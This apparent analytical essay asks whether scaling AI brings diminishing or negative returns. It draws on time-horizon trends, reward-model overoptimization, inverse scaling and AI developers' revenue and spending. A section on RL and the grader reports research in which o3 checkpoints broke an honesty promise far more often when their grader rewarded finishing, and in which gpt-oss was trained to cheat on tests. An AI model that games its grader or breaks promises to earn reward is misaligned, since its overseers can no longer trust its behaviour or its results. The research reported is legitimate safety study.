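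Ge and colleagues' simple sigmoid fits the fifteen horizons much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But the comparison favours the sigmoid because it has an extra parameter and because METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while this comparison measures them in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They describe a plateau as a plausible alternative that shows how fragile exponential forecasts are, and accept that exponential growth might continue.

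Later measurements were well above the first forecast. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added eleven days after the preprint's date, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the lower bound is at the highest ceiling the sigmoid allows. In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

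The second forecast, of a plateau below the seven-month doubling trend, also looks too low. If GPT-5's horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about 10 hours by November 2026, but the measured horizon was about 40 hours. The comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks between versions, but that change would have to account for a factor of four. Cotra, who works at METR and expected exponential growth, guessed in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, and put only a 20% chance on more than about 40.

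A later inflection is still possible, and no amount of exponential data can rule one out. The dispute settles little about negative returns, since neither curve falls.

Both curves also plot capability against time, but measuring returns to scaling requires plotting it against compute or spending. If compute grew fivefold a year and nothing else changed, a tenfold increase in compute would multiply the horizon by about 5.5 if the horizon doubled every seven months, and by about 27 if it doubled every 3.6 months. Better algorithms supplied part of the growth in both periods, so these figures overstate the effect of compute alone.

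The limited range of tasks created a ceiling here too, though a less strict one than a maximum score of 100%. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite that January, only 31 of the 228 tasks were 8 hours or longer, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...*, also reports that models did worse on work that a program can't grade automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

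### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

El Louadi argued that if AI were automating its own improvement, each advance should take less effort, and saw no sign of this in 2025. A year later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found such a sign. After spending eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, METR's staff concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

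Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure is 1.4, either because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

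METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI help with research. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR takes no payment for such work, but Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The finding concerns tasks with clear answers, on which models do best.

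The acceleration is evidence about the whole process that turns money into capability, not evidence of higher returns to compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found no strong diminishing returns in the whole process that would stop a further speed-up (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI).

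Returns to research labour can diminish steeply even while overall progress speeds up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that since growth in compute hasn't sped up, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, algorithmic progress scales with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast. Ideas also get harder to find, so the boost to labour must keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace now takes about ten times the effective labour.

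### Why "half as much progress" has no fixed meaning

"Twice as fast" means twice as many AECI points per year, so its meaning depends on how those points are defined. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains how the Epoch index sets its unit. The index models a score as 1/(1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models. With α = 1, raising a score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit, and raising it from 50% to 88% counts as two. These distances depend on the choice of an S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit benchmark data equally well and would give different distances, though they would usually keep the models in much the same order.

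Time horizons have natural units, but they measure how long tasks take people, which isn't the same as capability. METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Lewis points out that this one upgrade added more minutes than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. But the upgrade was 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 doublings from a one-minute horizon to Opus 4.5.

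Suppose the next model made half as much progress as Opus 4.6 did. Its time horizon would be 932 minutes if progress is measured in minutes, or 1,126 minutes if it is measured in doublings. The second figure is a gain of 407 minutes, almost as many as the 426 that Opus 4.6 added. The data don't show which unit is the right measure of progress.

Switching to doublings doesn't fully solve this. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis suspects a similar artefact in the apparent acceleration of 2024, because newer benchmarks separate models more sharply, so the same improvement produces a bigger jump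 in score.

Changing the unit used to measure capability can make a slowdown appear or disappear, but it can't turn a rise into a fall. Much of the public argument about AI "hitting a wall" is about slowdowns.

A single index also leaves out differences that matter to users. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six recent models on tasks from the work of Epoch's staff. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same on Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82% when graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the six models met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the key findings.

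The 17-point difference comes from one organisation's work with a handful of models, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But if models with the same index score can differ this much in usefulness, a plot of usefulness against the index will have dips by chance.

### What a real decline would look like

A chart of the best model over time can't show a decline in capability, because the record can only rise or stay flat. If every new model from some date onward were worse than its predecessor, the chart would stop gaining points and look like a plateau. Detecting a decline requires data that include weaker models, but the sigmoid paper used only models that METR had labelled state of the art.

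The test setup must also stay the same, as must the amount of thinking a model may do before it answers. On the same setup, a new model beat Astra on ARC-AGI-3 by almost nine points. But comparing Astra's 100% from November with the new model's 79% on the standard setup would wrongly suggest a collapse in capability.

A model's estimated time horizon can fall even when it passes more tasks, so a fall should also be checked against results on individual tasks. Lewis describes a case in which Opus 4.6's estimated horizon fell by about 25% when the data were edited so that it passed all the short tasks it had failed. METR's formula has only one steepness parameter, β, so removing the short failures made the fitted curve steeper, and it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Noise can also make a real fall hard to detect, since a true halving of Opus 4.6's horizon, from 12 hours to 6, would have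 stayed inside its interval.

Benchmark ceilings make losses less difficult to find than gains. If one model scored 95% on an old exam and its successor scored 85%, the number of wrong answers would have tripled. Old, nearly saturated tests can therefore still detect a loss of basic abilities. They would not detect a decline on week-long projects if the successor still scored 95%. Detecting that decline requires harder tasks that models still sometimes fail.

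## Cases where more scale or optimization made results worse

Added compute has so far lowered loss and raised most broad test scores, but in some experiments more scale or optimization made an AI system worse. The experiment closest to the quadratic model optimized the AI system harder against a learned score, rather than enlarging it or training it on more text.

### Optimizing against a learned reward

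People can't grade every answer a language model produces during training, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Its score is a proxy for what people want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a system can optimize a proxy reward before the results get worse. Human judgements at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which the researchers used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's answers against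 a proxy and recorded the gold score along the way.

The simplest way to optimize is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. A larger n means more optimization. To measure how far this moves the system from where it started, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which is the average of ln(p/p₀) over the answers the optimized system gives. Here p is an answer's probability after optimization and p₀ its probability before. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

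KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gain in gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β are positive constants. This is the quadratic model with d in place of capability, so the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. A successful forecast is much better evidence of a peak than a close fit.

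The curve looks different when plotted against the number of samples, which is what the developer pays for. This table uses α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen only for illustration:

| Samples n | Distance d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

The decline mirrors the rise when plotted against d, but it is extremely slow when plotted against the number of samples, n. The gain peaks at 147 samples and returns to zero at about 24 million. Switching from d to n removes the symmetry, but the peak remains, as it would under any change of scale that preserves order.

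The formula describes an average over many prompts, and results for a single prompt can be erratic. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten samples, the highest proxy score went to "a sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it went to an answer about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it went to a pothole, and the gold score recovered to 0.55.

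### Reinforcement learning and what moves the peak

When Gao and colleagues used RL instead of best-of-n sampling, the gold reward still rose and then fell, but a different formula fitted:

R = d(α − β ln d).

The RL formula has slope α − β ln d − β, which is zero at d = e^(α/β − 1). At x times its peak distance, best-of-n sampling keeps a fraction x(2 − x) of its maximum gain, and RL keeps x(1 − ln x). At twice the peak distance, the best-of-n gain has disappeared, while RL keeps 61% of its maximum. Gao and colleagues accept that the RL formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tried alternatives with a finite slope there, but these either extrapolated worse or needed an extra constant.

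The two curves are hard to compare directly because RL moves much further in KL divergence for the same improvement. They look more alike when plotted against the proxy score, and RL reaches a somewhat higher gold reward before it declines.

The RL formula also fits results from methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of which answer was better as the outcome, and found that the formula had half the typical error of a quadratic. That quadratic was in the KL divergence rather than its square root, so the comparison doesn't count against the best-of-n formula, but it does show that a real peak need not be quadratic in whichever variable the analyst chooses.

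Larger reward models moved the peak to a larger d and made it higher. In the RL experiments, α was nearly the same for every reward-model size, while β shrank as the reward model grew. With α = 1, for example, cutting β from 0.4 to 0.3 would move the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3 and raise its height from 1.8 to 3.1. More training data for the reward model also helped once it had more than about 2,000 comparisons, but repeating the same data four times had no effect.

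Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of the model that writes the answers, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but in this comparison the decline came from optimizing harder against an imperfect score, and using a stronger model didn't make it start noticeably earlier.

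Gao and colleagues explain the shape by separating two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

extra points of gold reward. If the variances are equal, half of every apparent gain is real. This fraction is always positive, so noise of this kind makes optimization less rewarding but can't produce a peak. For that, something else has to go wrong. The likely cause is that optimization finds answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to length well past the point where it helps.

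One remedy is to collect fresh judgements and retrain the reward model as the answers change. If a developer splits the same total distance into k stages with a new reward model for each, the RL formula becomes

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The peak is then k times as far away and k times as high. This assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the stages become very short. For a developer who can measure the true outcome, stopping at the peak is easier. In these experiments, adding a KL divergence penalty during RL did no better than stopping early.

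The gold reward was a model's output, so the experiment leaves out the mistakes people make when they judge answers. The language models of 2022 also could not deliberately manipulate a reward model, and Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can. The conjecture that welfare may drop once an agent can game its evaluation is about models of that kind.

### When an incomplete goal eventually does harm

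In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimizing an incomplete proxy must eventually lower true utility. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and is better off with more of any of them, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives a robot a goal that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to score higher on that goal.

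Their main example is a system that recommends content. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The goal contains only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being and shifts resources evenly:

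| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 2 | 16.0 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 10 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 14 | 16.0 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system puts too few resources into revenue and engagement, so moving resources towards them raises true utility. Past 5, the loss of diversity and well-being outweighs the benefit of each further gain in the proxy. The last 0.14 increase in the proxy lowers true utility by almost 2.

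The general theorem requires that, for any level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Roughly, a large enough change in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. The theorem also requires that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough to bring true utility below a given level. Then optimizing any fixed proxy that increases with the attributes it covers eventually pushes true utility below that level, whatever search method the robot uses. In the recommendation example, the loss stops at 14.1 because the attributes can't go below zero.

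A sufficient condition for the set to be bounded is easier to check. It requires utility and resource use to each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. The resources needed per additional unit of an attribute must stay above some positive minimum. Each attribute's "sensitivity", the utility gained per unit of resources used on it, must never rise as the attribute grows and must approach zero.

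The theorem doesn't hold if the trade-offs never get worse. Suppose utility is s₁ + s₂, resources limit that sum to 1, and the robot maximizes s₁ alone. It can raise s₁ forever while lowering s₂ by the same amount, and utility stays at 1. An incomplete goal therefore produces a decline only if the omitted things become more valuable, relative to what the robot pursues, as they become scarce.

An eventual decline also does not imply an earlier rise. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that small changes will help if the goal covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the robot wastes nothing. In the table, revenue and engagement have the highest sensitivity until they reach 5, where all four attributes are equal. If the system had started at 6, true utility would have fallen from the beginning.

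Two changes to the set-up can prevent the decline. If the robot leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, every gain toward its goal is a real gain, but this is hard to arrange when nobody can list the omitted attributes. Or the person can revise the goal at regular intervals, choosing the attributes that matter most at the time. This works for a robot that wastes nothing, provided it doesn't change the world too much between revisions, so a robot that optimizes faster would need more frequent revisions. Greater capability can do damage here, but only because the goal or its supervision has not kept up.

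### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest launched in 2022, looked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes the results. The organizers selected eleven tasks. One asks for a version of a famous quotation that ends in an unusual word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending. Another redefines a mathematical constant and asks for its first digit.

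McKenzie and colleagues attribute the declines in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse, to four causes. Larger models had memorized more text and sometimes repeated it instead of following the prompt. They also imitated undesirable patterns in their training data more closely. Some tasks contained an easier question that models answered instead of the real one, and others included correct but misleading examples in the prompt. Because the contest asked people to look for declines, its eleven winning tasks show that declines occur but are weak evidence of how common they are.

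Most of the declines found in the Inverse Scaling Prize contest did not continue in larger models. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (Wei et al., 2022) tested the contest's eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of the largest model in the contest. Performance fell steadily with size on only four tasks. On six it fell and then rose, and on one it rose throughout. Giving the model a worked example or having it reason step by step reduced the declines further.

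A distracting question can produce a dip even if every relevant ability is improving. One of the prize tasks adds a "not" to multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are two choices, a model knows the underlying fact with probability g, and it takes account of the "not" with probability m. If it doesn't know the fact, it guesses. Its accuracy is then

(1 − g)/2 + gm.

A small model with g = 0 guesses and scores 50%. A medium model with g = 0.8 and m = 0.1 scores 18%, because it confidently answers the question as if the "not" were missing. A large model with g = 0.95 and m = 0.9 scores 88%. Both g and m rise at each step. An analyst who saw only the small and medium models would find a large, statistically solid decline, but would be wrong to extrapolate it to larger models.

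McKenzie and colleagues also report tasks on which performance rose at first and then fell, so a rise over the available sizes doesn't guarantee that the next size will do better on that task. The four tasks that kept declining on PaLM might or might not have recovered in a larger model. Either way, these would be narrow declines, since the models were improving on most other tests.

### Longer reasoning and longer pretraining

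Letting a model of the same size reason for longer before it answers usually improves accuracy, but Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which it reduces accuracy. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* describes these tasks, which include simple counting problems with irrelevant details, predictions from data with misleading features, and logic puzzles with many constraints.

When Claude models reasoned for longer on the counting problems, the irrelevant details distracted them more. OpenAI's o-series models resisted those details but were more likely to treat a problem as a familiar one because of its phrasing. In a task about predicting students' grades, longer reasoning shifted some models from study time, a sensible predictor, to weaker ones such as sleep. Showing the models a few solved examples largely corrected this.

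The input being scaled here is the length of a single chain of reasoning, and the decline is limited to tasks built to provoke it. The same models do better on hard mathematics when they reason for longer. A user who knows which kind of task it is can often avoid the decline by setting a shorter reasoning budget. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may not fail on the same questions, although someone could presumably write new questions that they would fail.

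Longer pretraining can cause a broader decline. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. The extra pretraining had made the model's parameters more sensitive to change, so fine-tuning did more damage to what it had already learned.

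This peak appears when a model of fixed size is pretrained on more and more data and then fine-tuned. It is more worrying than failure on a trick question because it affects several general benchmarks at once and pretraining loss doesn't reveal it. But 3 trillion tokens is about 3,000 per parameter, compared with the roughly 20 that make the best use of training compute. By the usual formula, the same compute could have trained a model of about 12 billion parameters on about 250 billion tokens, far outside the range where Springer and colleagues found the problem. Developers overtrain small models because they are cheap to run. If the decline appears, developers can go back to an earlier version, train a larger model, or fine-tune more gently.

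### Reinforcement learning and the grader

RL can also make a model better at earning reward without making it better at what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tests for this by measuring reward-seeking, the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output. When the grader rewards exactly what developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them.

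Højmark and colleagues separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on artificial documents that gave them different beliefs. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who value honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may recognise that as a test.

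They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run that included no safety training. In one coding task, the model has promised to be honest and can finish only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

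Further RL made the model less honest in one condition and more honest in the other, but its behaviour consistently came to depend more on the grader. The average over 14 coding evaluations showed a similar trend for style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions changed much less when the documents put two other parties in conflict, such as users and developers. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

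Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests had an even clearer effect, raising its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The input in the o3 experiment was RL training, and the harm occurs where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. The experiment didn't measure a fall in overall capability or in value to ordinary users. It also tested training checkpoints, not the released o3, which had safety training. But Højmark and colleagues doubt that the usual remedy would work reliably. Developers normally deal with a bad proxy by adding training examples where following it produces the wrong behaviour. A model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on the new examples too, so training creates no pressure to change its underlying strategy.

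The result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), the LessWrong user vigji tried to replicate it on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after RL on problems with checkable answers. It differs from o3 in too many ways for this to overturn the original finding, but the failed replication is a good reason not to assume that RL always makes models more reward-seeking.

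### What theory predicts about varied training

Two pieces of theory address why a trait such as reward-seeking might spread during RL. *Physics of RL*, a post from early 2026, uses a toy model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't. Skill at each approach improves separately with practice, and practice in one training environment partly carries over to others. If reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as more specific skills, it will become dominant when the training environments are varied enough, even if it was very rare at the start.

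A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a developer has 100 units of training to divide evenly among N environments. A habit that is useful in only one environment gets 100/N units of reinforcement there. Suppose a general strategy gets the same from that environment, plus a tenth as much from each of the others:

| Environments | Reinforcement of the specific habit | Reinforcement of the general strategy |
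|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 |
| 100 | 1 | 10.9 |

With the total amount of training held fixed, the general strategy goes from no advantage to an elevenfold one. Reward-seeking and careful reasoning are both general strategies, so the calculation doesn't imply that a varied curriculum produces mostly bad traits. *Physics of RL* also treats the two ways of working as entirely separate, an assumption its author calls unrealistic. A commenter on the post pointed out that the calculation leaves out the effort of reasoning about reward. If that reasoning depends on skills the AI needs anyway, developing those skills further might take less effort than reasoning about reward and still lead to high scores.

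Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on December 3 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, develops a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers verified it in experiments across different RL pipelines and models. The framework and the toy model both concern how often a trait appears. Showing that returns turn negative would also require estimating how often graders and developers disagree in real use, and how much harm each disagreement does.

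### Whether any of these is a peak in overall capability

None of these experiments found a peak in overall capability, meaning a scale past which new models do worse across a broad range of tasks even when their developers divide the compute sensibly.

In the best-of-n result, performance rises and then falls across a broad range of prompts, but the language model's parameters are the same at n = 1 and n = 60,000, so its capability can't have fallen. The choice among its answers got worse, and a better judge could have chosen well from the same 60,000. The recommendation example has no variable for capability, only a fixed goal that the system keeps pursuing. The overtraining experiment comes closest to a true loss of capability, because the model itself got worse on general benchmarks. However, the decline appeared only after fine-tuning, and it happened because one small model received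 far more data than its size justified.

These cases suggest how a decline in value could also occur in much stronger models. As models improve, developers rely on learned or automatic graders for work that people can't easily check. If the graders improve as quickly as the models and developers keep refreshing them, the peak in Gao and colleagues' formula keeps moving to higher levels of optimization. If the graders fall behind, developers could pass the peak without noticing, because the proxy score would still be rising.

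## Revenue and output from better models

Revenue can show a drop in a model's value to customers that a learned score misses, because customers who get less from a new model can stop paying for it. But sales also depend on prices and what rivals offer, and a developer can lose money on a model its customers value highly.

### What developers earn and spend

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed to go public in October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports that revenue in the first half of the year was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier. An amended filing added the third quarter, with the results that Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, describes:

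| Billions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 | +5.4 |
| Operating expenses | 10.6 | 17.5 | +6.9 |
| Operating profit or loss | +0.97 | −0.57 | −1.54 |
| Adjusted operating profit | about 2.2 | about 2.6 | about +0.3 |

In the first two rows, expenses rose by $6.9 billion and revenue by only $5.4 billion, which looks like a negative marginal return, but the company says the third quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It mainly blames the loss on computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under long contracts. The adjusted figures, calculated from reported margins of 19% and 15%, exclude the donations and stock-based pay. By that measure, costs rose by about $5 billion, slightly less than revenue did.

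Neither comparison isolates the return to a better model. The expenses combine the cost of serving current customers with the cost of developing next year's models. Revenue may have grown because the models improved, or because more firms had time to adopt them. Price cuts and discounts also reduced the quarter's revenue by about $600 million, partly because Anthropic launched new versions at lower prices.

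The net losses are much larger but much less informative. Anthropic's net loss was $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, reports that the same kind of charge made up $34 billion of the $42 billion loss in 2025. This charge grows when investors think the company is worth more, so it would be poor evidence that scaling destroys value.

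OpenAI's operating losses were far larger. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, figures that the writer Ed Zitron published and the *Financial Times* verified. Most of the cost of serving customers went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing.

The compute for a single training run costs little compared with these totals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at $500 million for a frontier run, about 3% of Anthropic's revenue for one quarter. That figure excludes failed runs, experiments, staff and the computing that serves customers.

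The companies that build data centres are spending more than the developers earn. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, 2026) puts planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, which adds up to as much as $740 billion. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the 2025 total at about $410 billion. Not all of this spending is for AI, and the buildings and chips will earn revenue for years.

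Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company needs sales to keep growing quickly. If they don't, costs alone could push it well past the peak in returns, even if customers still find its models useful.

### Whether customers still pay for a lead

OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies, and a buyer can switch models by changing one line of text. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* uses its weekly traffic from February 2024 to May 2026 to estimate how demand depends on capability:

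ln(s/s₀) = θk − λ ln p + other terms.

Here s is a model's share of traffic, s₀ is the share going to free and unranked models, k is capability in standard deviations, and p is price. The other terms cover factors such as speed and the developer's name. The estimate of θ is 2.74, so at the same price, a model one standard deviation more capable gets about 15 times the share (e^2.74). This multiple fell from 24 before May 2025 to 13 afterwards, when most traffic went to a few top models with similar capability.

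The effect also depends on the type of work. In data up to May 2025, the same lead multiplied a model's share of programming traffic by about 21 but its share of trivia traffic by only 1.7, and the trivia estimate is consistent with no effect. Programmers clearly had not reached a plateau by then, but customers with trivia questions may have.

A report in October 2026 suggested a much sharper decline. According to the report, a 10-point lead in intelligence now brought a model only 20% more developer traffic, down from nearly 69% in late 2025. The original appears to be The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers*. On a logarithmic scale, the advantage shrank by about two thirds in less than a year, but a lead that brings 20% more traffic still has a positive return.

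The size of the fall also calls for caution. If the points come from the index of Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks models, ten points may not mean the same thing in both periods, because the organization rescales the index whenever it revises the benchmarks. The advantage would also shrink if leading models had become more expensive relative to the rest, even if customers valued capability as much as before.

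Meanwhile, weekly traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens at the start of December 2025 to 250 trillion in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). For a model with 1% of the traffic, a 69% boost was worth about 0.04 trillion tokens a week at the start of that period, and a 20% boost was worth 0.5 trillion at the end. A smaller percentage boost could therefore bring in far more business. Token counts overstate the growth in value, though, because AI agents now send most of the tokens and may reread their own work dozens of times during one task.

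Selland (2026), in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, asks whether leading models now offer more performance than ordinary customers can use, an idea he takes from the business scholar Clayton Christensen. In about six weeks of OpenRouter data, roughly 80% of the volume went to models priced below $1 per million input tokens, and only 3.3% to models priced at $5 or more. These shares show how much routine work there is for cheap models, but they don't measure revenue. If the cheap tokens cost 20 cents per million on average, the 3.3% would bring in about as much money as the 80%. Overshooting would also produce a plateau rather than a peak, as long as the cheaper model stays on sale.

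Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, found that users sent more messages as models improved. Messages per user rose in every industry it studied, including by 47% in software and 54% in media and advertising. Cursor has an interest in this conclusion, and more messages could also mean more failed attempts. But the figures are hard to reconcile with customers finding better models less useful.

### Falling prices and short-lived models

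A developer's revenue can fall even when its model is as useful as ever, because someone else soon sells the same performance for less. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching leading models' scores on six benchmarks fell between April 2023 and March 2025. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but the fastest declines were recent, so Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

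If prices fall 40-fold a year, work that costs $1,000 today will cost $25 next year. A developer that offered nothing better would need to sell 40 times as much work to keep its revenue the same, but its customers would save $975 on each such job. Revenue from a fixed level of capability can therefore fall sharply while the value of that capability to customers rises. Ord worries that developers have to pay for answer-time compute with every answer. Epoch AI similarly argues that this burden may not last long, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly.

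Prices fall more slowly on average across the models that customers use. After adjusting for capability, speed and other features, the depreciation paper finds that prices fell by 71% a year, or about 3.4-fold. Almost all of this decline came from new models. Developers rarely change the posted price of an existing model, so an old model mostly loses customers instead of getting cheaper.

The median frontier model on OpenRouter lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period and about 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four fifths of the lost share. The half-life was nine weeks in programming, but there was no measurable decline in translation. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a shorter half-life of six weeks on Vercel, a platform for building and running web applications.

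The 96% is a fall in market share. OpenRouter's total revenue grew about twelvefold over a typical frontier model's first year, so the median model still on sale after a year earned only about 8% less than it had at launch. But OpenRouter's revenue has grown faster than the big developers' total revenue. If it had grown only as fast as theirs, the same model would have earned 67% to 78% less than at launch.

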